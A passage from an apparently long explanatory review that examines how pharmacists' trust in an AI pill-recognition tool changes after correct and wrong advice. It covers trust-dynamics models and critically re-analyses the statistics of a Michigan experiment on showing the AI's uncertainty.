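| Momentary trust | 60 | 64 | 67 | 69 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| Trust change | – | +4 | +3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | −18 | +3 | +2 |

Her end trust is 60. Her average trust is 649 / 10 = 64.9, and the area is 589, or 65.4 when divided by nine. Her mean trust change is +2.25 after correct advice and −18 after the error. A colleague who left the slider at 60 throughout would have the same end trust, even though the error did not change his trust.

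The first rating has no trust change because there is no earlier rating to subtract from it. A session of 100 decisions therefore gives 99 changes, and the analysis of trust changes excludes any AI error on the first bottle.

### A check on published tables

The trust changes in a session add up to the last rating minus the first, because each rating in between is added once and subtracted once. In the example, the eight gains total 18 points and the one loss is 18 points, so the changes add up to zero, and the first and last ratings are both 60.

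Readers can check a published table of the mean trust change for each kind of outcome. They can multiply each mean by its number of observations, add the products and divide by the number of participants. The result should equal the average difference between last and first ratings, which can't exceed 100 points in either direction.

The experiment on advice timing by Kim and colleagues shows why the check is useful. When 50 pharmacists saw the AI's advice before deciding, the mean changes in trust were reported as +2.14 (2,868 observations), +1.60 (1,088), −15.98 (76) and −12.78 (800). Multiplying each mean by its number of observations and adding the results gives about −3,560 points, or −71 per pharmacist. If the table is taken literally, average trust must have fallen by that much during the block, for example from 90 to 19.

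A more likely explanation is that some trust changes are missing. Fifty pharmacists with 99 changes each should give 4,950 observations, but the table has 4,832. Kim and colleagues removed changes more than three standard deviations from the mean before the analysis, and with any change missing, the rest need not add up to the difference between starting and final trust. If trust really ended about where it began, the 118 missing changes must have averaged about +30 points. Many of them could be rebounds, in which a pharmacist who had lowered the slider sharply after an error raised it again after the next correct recommendation. Removing rebounds would make trust look harder to regain than it was. The table could also contain an error.

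### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilization

Yang and colleagues describe three regularities in how trust changes as people use a machine. They call them continuity, negativity bias and stabilization.

**Continuity** means that trust at one moment depends strongly on trust at the moment before. A pharmacist who rates the AI 80 on one bottle is likely to rate it near 80 on the next. Researchers test this with autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a person's ratings and the same person's ratings a fixed number of decisions later. If that number is k and M is the person's average trust, the autocorrelation is

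r(k) = Σ [T(i) − M] × [T(i + k) − M] / Σ [T(i) − M]²

where the upper sum runs from i = 1 to n − k and the lower one from i = 1 to n. For the ten invented ratings, r(1) is 0.43 and r(2) is almost exactly zero. So neighbouring ratings resemble each other, and ratings two decisions apart do not.

Almost any lasting attitude would pass this test. So would the ratings of a participant who often doesn't bother to move the slider, if it stays where she last left it. A low autocorrelation is ambiguous too, because she may be responding closely to each new recommendation or moving the slider carelessly. Because one person's successive ratings tend to be similar, 100 ratings from one pharmacist contain much less information than one rating from each of 100 pharmacists.

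**Negativity bias** means that a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it. Yang and colleagues trace the evidence back to John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants rated their trust after each trial, and it rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply on the two trials when it failed. Yang and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a picture aid that failed much more often. Their results also show that trust depended on how the person had done:

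| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Mean trust change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

People who had been right on their own lost 5.0 points of trust when bad advice led them to a wrong final answer, but only 3.7 when they ignored it. The advice was equally wrong in both cases, so they were partly judging the aid by the outcome. If pharmacists respond the same way, they will lose less trust in the AI after an error they catch than after one they follow. Good advice raised trust more when it corrected a mistake (+1.9) than when it confirmed a right answer (+1.2). A skilled pharmacist may therefore come to trust an accurate AI more slowly than a less skilled pharmacist would, because it will correct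 her mistakes less often.

Arithmetic alone can explain some of the difference between how much trust rises after a correct answer and how much it falls after an error. Suppose an aid is right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and a person's trust ends where it began. The gains and losses must cancel out, so the average loss has to be four times the average gain, whatever the person thinks about errors. Larger average changes after failures are therefore weaker evidence of negativity bias than they appear.

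**Stabilization** means that an average person's trust settles with repeated use of the same machine. The same error should then reduce trust less on the ninetieth bottle than on the fifth. Stable trust isn't necessarily calibrated, because it can settle at a level that is too high or too low for the machine's reliability.

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) similarly describes trust ratings in simulated driving that rose gradually while the automation was reliable, fell sharply when participants found that it was imperfect, and recovered gradually if nothing else went wrong. Kim and colleagues have since tested for all three patterns in pharmacists and report finding them.

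### A model that combines the three

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the three regularities into a model that predicts a person's trust from the machine's record of successes and failures. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over that range whose shape depends on two positive parameters, α and β. Here α stands for the evidence in the machine's favour and β for the evidence against it. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

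predicted trust = α / (α + β)

α increases by a fixed amount wˢ after each success, and β increases by a fixed amount wᶠ after each failure. Each person has their own wˢ, wᶠ, and starting values of α and β.

To illustrate the model, Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With those weights and invented starting values of α = 60 and β = 40, four decisions go like this:

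| Event | α | β | Predicted trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | – |
| AI is right | 80 | 40 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| AI is right | 100 | 40 | 0.71 | +0.05 |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 90 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| AI is right | 120 | 90 | 0.57 | +0.05 |

Continuity comes from carrying α and β over from one decision to the next. Stabilization follows because a given weight changes trust less as the totals grow. If the person instead starts with 40 successes and 10 failures, α is 860, β is 540, and trust is 0.61. One more failure lowers trust by only 0.02.

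In this model, a failure can lower trust more than a success raises it even without a negativity bias. If both weights are equal, a person whose trust is 0.8 loses four times as much from a failure as she gains from a success, because she has more trust to lose than to gain. A real bias requires wᶠ to be larger than wˢ, and Guo and Yang found that it generally was. Even with this bias, a success can change trust more than a failure when trust is low. In the example, this would happen if trust started below one third.

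If the machine is right with a constant probability r, predicted trust eventually settles at

r × wˢ / [r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ]

This equals r only when the two weights are equal. With weights of 20 and 50, trust in an AI that is right 82% of the time settles at 0.65, and trust in one that is right 98.5% of the time settles at 0.96. The slider question isn't about probability, so a rating below the AI's accuracy doesn't prove that a person trusts it too little. If a slider position of 65 did mean "I expect this AI to be right 65% of the time", a person with these weights would permanently underrate the first AI.

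Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had controlled four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 threat detections. The drones' reliability was 70, 80 or 90%. To predict one person's ratings, they estimated typical parameter values from the other 38 people, then adjusted those values to fit that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical prediction error (the root mean square error) was 0.072, or about seven points out of 100. Two older models, which Guo and Yang had modified to use only the machine's performance history, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. One of them, OPTIMo, normally also uses the person's behaviour, so it may have been at a disadvantage.

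The model's biggest simplification for pill verification is that it gives every failure the same weight, so a miss and a false alarm lower trust equally. Pharmacists in the first Michigan experiment lost more trust after misses, so a version for pharmacies would need at least two failure weights. The model also assumes that the AI's accuracy stays constant, but accuracy would change if the pharmacy updated the software or started to stock pills that the network confuses.

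Newer models relax other assumptions. *TIP* (2023) covers teams with several people and several robots, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a model based only on each person's direct experience. That could matter in a pharmacy, where a pharmacist may hear about the AI's latest mistake from a technician without having seen it. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues used data from 51 people to build a model that responds differently to good and bad performance. They intend it for monitoring a supervisor's trust with very little self-reporting.

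### Does asking 100 times change the answer?

A pharmacist who has to rate the AI after every bottle may watch it more closely than she would at work. She may also feel that she should change her rating whenever something happens. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, tried to avoid this by making the ratings optional. They reasoned that people who have to rate at regular intervals would start to expect an event to base each rating on. Their 65 participants directed a robot arm on a simulated space station and could move a trust slider whenever they liked. The timing of the ratings depended mainly on how far the robot had got with its task, and much less on whether it succeeded or how much people trusted it.

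If ratings were optional, researchers studying pill verification would not get one after every AI error. Making ratings optional also would not show whether compulsory ratings change behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups the same AI and the same bottles, ask only one group for ratings, and compare how often each group followed wrong advice. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

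The pharmacist experiments can't show whether rating trust after every decision changes how pharmacists work. In the timing experiment, Kim and colleagues asked for trust ratings only in the blocks with AI, because the other block had no AI to rate. If pharmacists worked more slowly or carefully with the AI, part of the difference could come from having to rate it.

Researchers could reduce the problem by asking less often. When Guo and Yang gave their model only some of the ratings after the first ten, the prediction error was 0.059 with every second rating, 0.072 with every tenth and 0.085 with every twenty-fifth. So ten ratings at the start and one every ten decisions after that, 19 in all, would show the general course of a person's trust over 100 bottles fairly well. They would show much less about how a single error affects trust, since a rating might come nine bottles after the error.

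### Immediate feedback makes misses visible

Participants in these experiments find out immediately whether the AI was right, but working pharmacists often don't. A recheck usually exposes a false alarm, but if the AI and the pharmacist both miss an error, the pharmacist may hear about it weeks later from the patient, or never.

If the error on the third decision in the Beta model's worked example was a miss that the pharmacist didn't notice, she would think the AI had approved a good bottle. α would then rise to 120 and β would stay at 40. Her trust would rise to 0.75, whereas feedback would have lowered it to 0.53. Guo and Yang say their model assumes that people immediately know how the machine performed, and that further research should examine delayed results.

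Trust at work may therefore depend much more on false alarms than it does in the experiments, and less on misses, which can hurt patients. An AI that produced few false alarms and many misses could keep a pharmacist's trust for a long time. The experiments are better evidence of how pharmacists respond to errors they know about than of how their trust would develop over a year of work.

### Ceilings and personal habits

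The ends of the slider also limit the changes in trust that a rating can record. A pharmacist at 95 can go up only five points but down 95, so even an impressive recommendation can barely raise the rating. If many participants are close to 100, researchers may fail to detect a real difference between two displays. A pharmacist who keeps the slider at zero can't report any further loss of trust.

People also differ in how they use the slider. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their ratings roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" moved the slider up and down a lot, and "disbelievers" kept it low throughout. Four people gave very low ratings almost all the time. Chung and Yang (2024) also found three types among 130 people who did a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector.

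Analyzing changes in trust partly solves this problem, because subtracting each rating from the next removes differences in where people start. But people also differ in how far they move the slider for the same change of mind. A drop of 20 points might be routine for an oscillator and exceptional for someone who rarely moves the slider more than two. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of that person's changes makes people more comparable, but it also hides real differences in how strongly they react. Deleting extreme changes, as Kim and colleagues did, removes the most data from the people who move the slider furthest. In a study of 30 or 50 pharmacists, a few such people can noticeably change an average.

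## An experiment on showing the AI's uncertainty: the trust ratings

Between January and May 2023, the Michigan group tested whether pharmacists trust the AI more when they can see how uncertain its predictions are. All participants had the check plot, and half also had the uncertainty plot. Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded that the uncertainty plot significantly raised trust, based on one final rating from each of 30 pharmacists and a lenient statistical test. The ratings after individual bottles are more informative, because the uncertainty plot raised trust after some outcomes and lowered it after others.

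### Design of the experiment

The researchers recruited pharmacists through the email lists of two professional networks, one in Minnesota and one at the University of Michigan. They screened 40 people and randomised 31, of whom 30 finished, 15 in each group. Half worked in community pharmacies and six in hospitals. Each received $150. The software tracked eye movements through a webcam, so the researchers excluded anyone whose glasses had more than one power, which probably kept out many older pharmacists.

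Participants worked on their own computers, after a short video call to check the lighting and a 15-minute video tutorial. Each checked 200 bottles in two blocks of 100, one with the AI and one without. The experiment randomized which group each pharmacist joined and which block came first. Both groups saw the same bottles in the same order in the AI block, so differences between the bottles can't explain a difference between the groups. The block without the AI used different bottles.

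The feedback after each decision included whether the bottle was correctly filled. The median session took about an hour.

In the AI block, 24 of the 100 bottles were misfills, a share the researchers took from an earlier simulated verification study and many times the rate in real pharmacies. The AI correctly approved 60 bottles, correctly rejected 22, wrongly rejected 16 and wrongly approved two. Its advice to accept was right 97% of the time (60 of 62), but its advice to reject was right only 58% of the time (22 of 38). A pharmacist who noticed this would have had good reason to doubt the AI when it showed a red X.

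Overall, the advice was right for 82 bottles. That is above the 70% reliability at which Tsai and colleagues say imperfect automation becomes better than none.

Lester and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions from the same experiment and put the AI's accuracy at 79%, because three of the 22 correct rejections followed a wrong identification.

### How trust changed after each outcome

| Outcome | Bottles | Trust with check plot only | Trust with uncertainty plot added | Difference between groups, in standard deviations | P |
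|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 60 | Rose | Rose more | 0.21 | <.001 |
| Correct rejection | 22 | Rose | Fell | 0.31 | <.001 |
| False alarm | 16 | Fell | Fell about as much | 0.05 | .49 |
| Miss | 2 | Fell | Fell more | 0.71 | <.001 |

Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty plot trusted the AI less after it correctly rejected a misfill. This is odd, because stopping a misfill is the most useful thing the AI can do, and the pharmacists learned immediately that the bottle was wrong.

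Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the plots looked. On all 60 correct approvals, the histogram was a solid green bar. On 16 of the 22 correct rejections, it was wide and multicoloured. In those cases, pharmacists saw a red X next to a histogram that suggested uncertainty, and apparently gave the AI little credit for being right. One participant said of this combination, "I was even less trusting of the AI tool."

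The loss of trust was mostly undeserved. The network had identified the pill correctly in 19 of the 22 correct rejections, so at least 13 of the 16 plots that looked uncertain accompanied a correct identification. But a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that the plot did harm. One participant slowed down when the plot turned red and yellow, and another double-checked. Both are sensible responses to an uncertain rejection, although the second participant also reported less confidence.

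Some pharmacists may instead have misread a tall green bar as a sign that the bottle was correct. The bar would then have seemed to contradict the red X next to it, which might have made them trust the AI less. One participant warned that the plot would be too much for people who are less comfortable with statistics or technology.

The existing ratings could help separate these explanations. Trust should drop after the 16 wide histograms if unsure-looking plots lowered it, and after the other six if misreading did. Kim and colleagues report the result for all 22 together. They also acknowledge not controlling the histograms' width. Correct approvals always came with a sure-looking plot and correct rejections usually did not, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of the advice and the plot's appearance. A better test would show both narrow and wide histograms with each kind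 of advice.

### Why confident errors may cost more trust

Misses lowered trust in both groups, but more in the group that saw the uncertainty histogram. Kim and colleagues suggest that these pharmacists saw the misses as "confident" errors, because the histogram showed high certainty when the AI approved the wrong pills. Pharmacists without the histogram could suppose that the AI had narrowly misjudged a hard case. The researchers cite earlier studies of alarms that show how likely a problem is, in which trust fell further when an alarm showing a high likelihood proved wrong.

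Two other explanations fit the results less well. One is that the group with the plot had somewhat higher trust on average, so its ratings had more room to drop. But that group should then also have lost more trust than the other after false alarms, and it did not. The other explanation is that people tend to lose more trust when they follow bad advice than when they overrule it. But the group with the plot followed the misses slightly less often (5 of 30 decisions, against 7 of 30), which should have made its losses smaller.

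The confident-error explanation is therefore plausible, but the evidence is weaker than P<.001 suggests. There were two misses for each of the 30 pharmacists, so only 60 ratings followed a miss. The statistical model has almost 3,000 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information) because it estimates random variation from the ratings after every bottle. Ratings seem to vary more after misses than after other outcomes, so pooling them all probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

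A rough check uses the published effect size. For two groups with n independent observations each and a difference of d standard deviations,

t = d / √(2 / n)

If the 0.71 refers to the spread of ratings after misses, and a pharmacist's reactions to the two misses are unrelated, n is 30, which gives t = 2.8 and a two-tailed P of about .008. If each pharmacist reacts to both misses in the same way, the second miss adds no information, so n is 15, t is 1.9 and P is about .06. The true P is probably between these two values.

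Every pharmacist also saw the same two misses, on the same two bottles. The comparison between groups is fair for those bottles, but adding more pharmacists would not show whether other misses have the same effect. To find out, researchers would need to include more misses, with different drugs and with some plots that suggest high certainty and others that suggest low certainty.

Kim and colleagues also predicted that misses would lower trust more than false alarms. With both groups combined, they did (P<.001, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations). One participant explained that a false alarm lowered trust less because the AI should be "a cautionary tool". When the researchers analysed the groups separately, the difference was significant only with the uncertainty plot (P<.001, against P=.26 without it). Trust also fell more after misses in the group without the plot, but two misses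 per pharmacist were too few to measure the difference well, so the result doesn't show that the type of error made no difference to them.

### Larger swings in trust

Across both groups, AI errors changed trust more than correct advice did (z=−11.30, P<.001), which Kim and colleagues interpret as negativity bias. The mix of 82 correct recommendations and 18 errors would produce much of this pattern anyway, because if trust ends where it began, the average loss per error must be about 4.6 times the average gain per correct recommendation.

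Ratings from the group that saw the uncertainty plot also had lower autocorrelation, meaning each rating resembled the earlier ones less. In the researchers' view, these pharmacists relied less on previous bottles and more on the information in front of them, which is an advantage of a more transparent display.

That could be an advantage if trust moved in the right direction, but it moved in the wrong direction after correct rejections. A pharmacist whose trust falls whenever the histogram looks untidy will have a low autocorrelation without necessarily knowing better when to follow the AI.

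### Did the uncertainty plot raise trust overall?

The claim that the plot raised trust comes from the last of the 100 ratings. That rating was 0.68 standard deviations higher in the group with the plot (t=1.85 with 28 degrees of freedom, P=.04). Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 with the plot and 70.3 without it, but this difference was not significant (P=.16).

Both P values come from one-tailed tests. A one-tailed test gives the probability of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if the plot has no effect. A two-tailed test also counts equally large differences in the other direction, which doubles the P value here. The two-tailed P values are about .07 for end trust and .31 for average trust, so neither is significant at the usual threshold of .05.

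The groups were so small that whether the difference is significant depends on the choice of test. With 15 people in each group, a difference has to exceed about 0.62 standard deviations to be significant in a one-tailed test and about 0.75 in a two-tailed test. The observed difference of 0.68 is significant only in the one-tailed test.

Kim and colleagues justify the one-tailed test by their main hypothesis, that showing the AI's probabilities would make it more transparent and so raise trust. They cite two experiments that give this prediction some support. In a military experiment, participants choosing routes for unmanned vehicles trusted an AI agent more when it disclosed its reasoning and uncertainty. In the other, visual explanations raised trust in software that classified leaves. A one-tailed test is legitimate if researchers have good reason to predict an increase and would treat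 a decrease the same as no effect. It also makes a real increase easier to detect, which matters with only 30 participants.

But the plot could realistically have lowered trust. Showing people the AI's uncertainty can easily make them trust it less, as this plot apparently did after correct rejections. A pharmacy deciding whether to add the plot would want to know about a decrease, so a two-tailed test seems more appropriate.

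It is also unclear when the researchers decided to predict a direction. *Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), the manuscript they first submitted to the journal, states no hypotheses and describes the analysis only as an independent samples t-test. Its P values, .037 and .155, are already one-tailed, so the researchers did not switch to one-tailed tests during peer review. However, the directional hypothesis appears only in the published version.

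The published P value of .20 for the difference in trust propensity between the groups is also one-tailed (the two-tailed value is about .40), although nobody had reason to predict that random assignment would favour one group. The hypothesis therefore looks less like the reason for using one-tailed tests.

The researchers also tested their hypothesis about trust in general twice, once with end trust and once with average trust, which raises the chance of a false positive. A simple correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from .05 to .025, and even the one-tailed p-value of .037 is above that.

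Kim and colleagues argue that finding a significant difference despite the small sample indicates a large effect, but significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. If the plot really raised end trust by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would have to overestimate the effect at least twofold to reach significance. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.68 is medium to large, since "large" starts at 0.8.

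### Differences between the two groups

The pharmacists who saw the uncertainty plot had an average age of 35.7, against 43.1 in the other group. Lester and colleagues report this as a difference of 0.68 standard deviations, with a P value of .07. Those figures are almost exactly the same as for end trust with a two-tailed test. The plot can't have changed anyone's age, so random assignment alone produced a difference of this size, and it could have produced the difference in end trust too.

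The age gap may also have affected trust directly, though the direction is uncertain. Older pharmacists had a higher propensity to trust machines in Whitaker's survey, which would have favoured the group without the plot, but younger ones may be more comfortable with a new kind of display. The groups also differed in experience and workplace. Five of the 15 pharmacists without the plot had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one of the 15 with it. One pharmacist without the plot worked in a hospital, compared with five with it.

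Despite being younger, the group with the plot apparently started with a higher trust propensity, by about 0.31 standard deviations. How much this affected end trust depends on how strongly propensity predicts trust in this AI. If the correlation were 0.53, as McGrath and colleagues found for the medical app described as performing well, the initial difference would account for 0.31 × 0.53 = 0.16 standard deviations, or about a quarter of the difference in end trust. If it were near zero, as they found for the app described as performing badly, the initial difference would account for almost none of it. It is hard to tell where the pharmacists' AI falls between those two apps, because it was right 82% of the time but gave many false alarms.

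End trust may also depend on which bottle came last. The plot increased both the trust gained after a correct approval and the trust lost after a miss, so the gap between the groups would tend to be wider after a correct approval than after a miss. Adding participants would not remove this problem, because everyone saw the bottles in the same order. Averaging each pharmacist's last ten ratings would reduce it.

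The gap may really have grown during the session. One participant was sceptical of the unfamiliar plot at first but said trust "built up quickly" with more examples. If others felt the same, average trust would understate the plot's effect on people who were used to it. A graph of both groups' average ratings over the 100 bottles would help distinguish steady growth from a jump at the end.

The results are compatible with both no effect and a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in end trust runs from about −0.1 to 1.4 standard deviations. The difference in average trust was 6.6 points, with an interval from about −6 to 20 points. The plot of the AI's uncertainty probably did not lower overall trust by much, but it is still unclear whether it raised trust. The group's later experiment on advice timing did not compare pharmacists with and without the plot.

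### Higher trust and better-calibrated trust

In the report of that later experiment, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite the higher end trust as a sign that transparency leads to better-calibrated trust. End trust can't show this, because a higher rating is an improvement only for a pharmacist who trusted the AI too little before, and the experiment had no independent measure of how much trust was right.

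The histograms in this experiment were also a poor guide to the most dangerous errors, the misfills that the AI approved. They showed high confidence on all 60 correct approvals but also on these misses, so a pharmacist who saw green boxes could not use the histogram to tell a correct bottle from a misfill. One participant said that an all-green plot made the decision easier, which is risky when the bottle is a misfill.

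Even well-calibrated trust may not improve decisions much if the same cases are hard for both people and the AI. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), showing people the AI's confidence improved the calibration of their trust but had little effect on the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers suggest this was because the people and the AI largely made the same mistakes. Pill verification may have the same problem. If the histogram shows that the AI is uncertain about two nearly identical tablets, the pharmacist still has to tell them apart herself.

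## The same experiment: decisions, response times and eye movements

The pharmacists who saw the uncertainty plot ended the session with higher trust in the AI, but they were less likely than those who saw only the check plot to follow its correct advice to accept a bottle. Lester and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions and response times of these 30 pharmacists, and Tsai and colleagues analysed their eye movements.

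### How researchers measure reliance

Most measures of reliance come from research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then makes the decision. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies that put an AI in the advisor's role became common around 2020.

The simplest measure of trust is agreement, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because people can agree with advice they never used. The AI in the Michigan experiment was right about 82 of 100 bottles, so a pharmacist who ignored its advice and judged every bottle correctly would agree with it 82% of the time.

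To separate reliance from agreement, researchers can ask for one decision before the advice and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results:

| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

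If a person's first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. When there are only two options, such as accept and reject, every case outside the table is one where the first decision matched the advice.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* used this two-step design with 223 dermatologists, who made 24 classifications alone and then again with AI advice. Their average accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%, but this average combines a 3% rise when the advice was right with a 7% fall when it was wrong.

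For numerical answers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pharmacist guesses that a vial holds 80 tablets, the AI counts 100 and she settles on 90, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when her first answer equals the advice, because the formula's denominator is then zero. For accept-or-reject decisions the weight can only be 0 or 1, so it gives no more information than a count of switches.

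The Michigan pharmacists decided only once per bottle, with the advice already on the screen. In that design, researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they overrule correct advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same definitions. Both counts include mistakes people would have made anyway. If a pharmacist would have misread an imprint without help, and the AI wrongly approves the same bottle, her mistake counts as over-reliance.

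Response time and gaze are even less direct measures of trust. A pharmacist who clicks quickly after seeing four green boxes may have skipped her own check, or the pill may have been easy to recognise. If she looks at the histogram for a long time, she may be weighing the evidence, or she may not understand it.

### Nurses and physicians who accepted wrong advice

A clinical experiment shows how far trust ratings and decisions can diverge. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each. A language model had written a diagnosis and recommendation for every case, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it was right.

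The pharmacists accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). Yet even before they received any feedback, they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. On average, they seem to have sensed a problem with the wrong recommendations.

The 50% is an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because nobody worked through the cases without AI and some participants may have reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. The rejections also include 50 cases in which a participant recorded no decision within the 45-second limit. Without those cases, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones. The sample came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify anyone's licence. The trust score partly measured intended behaviour, since one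 of its three questions asked how likely the person was to act on the advice. That should have made trust and behaviour look more alike, so the gap between them is more striking.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment in which wrong advice had a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, which may have made the radiologists less wary of later ones.

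### What the pharmacists decided

The table shows the share of correct decisions. The counts were calculated from the published percentages and the number of bottles each group of 15 pharmacists checked.

| Bottle and advice | Uncertainty plot | Check plot only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill, AI advises rejecting | 96.1% (317 of 330) | 91.8% (303 of 330) | 81.2% |
| Right fill, AI advises accepting | 94.1% (847 of 900) | 99.2% (893 of 900) | 94.6% |
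| Right fill, AI advises rejecting (false alarm) | 86.2% (207 of 240) | 81.2% (195 of 240) | 94.6% |
| Misfill, AI advises accepting (miss) | 83.3% (25 of 30) | 76.7% (23 of 30) | – |
| All bottles | 93.1% | 94.2% | 91.3% |

The no-AI column covers all right fills or all misfills in the block without AI, which is why 94.6% appears twice.

Pharmacists were more accurate with either display than without AI, and the overall difference among the three conditions was significant (P=.001). The check-plot group made 18 more correct decisions out of 1,500 than the group with the other display, but chance could easily produce that gap (P is about .18 even if every decision is treated as independent).

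Comparisons with the no-AI block are also less reliable, particularly for the false alarms, because that block used different bottles, as Lester and colleagues acknowledge. Pharmacists approved 81 to 86% of the correct fills that drew false alarms, compared with 94.6% of correct fills without AI. The wrong advice may have misled them, but the difference may also come from the photographs, because the researchers took the false-alarm bottles from those that the network had misidentified. If those photographs are also harder for people, pharmacists would have rejected more of them even without advice.

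Agreement with the AI can be a misleading measure of reliance. The check-plot group agreed with the AI on 83% of bottles and the uncertainty-plot group on 80%, but pharmacists who ignored the AI and performed as they did in the no-AI block would have agreed with it on about 76%.

Pharmacists shown the uncertainty plot made 14 fewer errors of over-reliance than the check-plot group, but 32 more of under-reliance. The check-plot group followed 52 of 270 wrong recommendations (19%) and overruled 34 of 1,230 right ones (3%). With the uncertainty plot, pharmacists followed 38 wrong recommendations (14%) and overruled 66 right ones (5%).

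### Two decisions behind the claimed protection against misses

Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty plot acted as a safeguard when the AI approved a misfill. They base this on a difference of two decisions, as pharmacists with the plot rejected 25 of these 30 bottles and those without it rejected 23.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a P value of about .75 for that difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14 percentage points in favour of the check plot alone to 27 in favour of the uncertainty plot. Even these results overstate the evidence, because the 30 decisions in each group came from 15 people looking at the same two bottles.

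Both groups also rejected these misfills about as often as pharmacists did without AI (81.2%). Either the AI's wrong approvals had little influence, or these two misfills were easier to spot than most. The experiment can't show which, because the AI missed only two misfills.

There is better evidence that the plot helped pharmacists reject misfills the AI had flagged. They rejected 317 of 330 with the plot and 303 of 330 without it (P ≈ .02 if the decisions are independent, and higher if some pharmacists are consistently better than others). But the AI's advice was right in those cases, so the plot did not protect anyone from a bad recommendation.

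### Better judgement or more caution?

A pharmacist can catch more misfills by getting better at recognising them or simply by rejecting more bottles. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between how often people follow advice and how well they can tell one situation from another. Signal detection theory, which Kim and colleagues use to classify the AI's errors, offers a simple way to estimate the pharmacists' ability:

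d′ = z(share of misfills rejected) − z(share of right fills rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. A pharmacist who rejects both kinds of bottle equally often has a d′ of 0.

| Condition | Misfills rejected | Right fills rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 81.2% | 5.4% | 2.5 |
| Check plot only | 90.6% | 4.6% | 3.0 |
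| Uncertainty plot | 95.0% | 7.5% | 3.1 |

These values are rough because they pool different people's decisions. They suggest that AI advice improved pharmacists' ability to tell good bottles from bad ones, by about the same amount with either display. The main difference between the displays is that pharmacists with the uncertainty plot were more inclined to reject bottles.

Lester and colleagues similarly think the histogram introduced doubt, so that pharmacists rejected more bottles "regardless of the AI’s advice". That is not quite right, because on false alarms the group with the histogram rejected fewer bottles than the other group (33 against 45).

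Pharmacists who saw the plot rejected 53 correct fills that the AI had approved, compared with seven in the other group. These rejections are hard to explain, because Kim and colleagues report that the histogram for every one of those bottles was a solid green bar. If the plot made pharmacists doubtful, the doubt must have carried over from other bottles, or some pharmacists must have misread the bar.

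The excess could also come from a few people. The 53 rejections average 3.5 per pharmacist, but one person who rejected 30 good bottles would account for most of them. The no-AI results combine both groups, so they don't show whether the pharmacists with the plot already tended to reject more good bottles. The pharmacists with the plot approved 94.1%, almost the same as the 94.6% without AI, so the correct advice to accept may have made no difference to them.

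### What a different kind of explanation did for other inspectors

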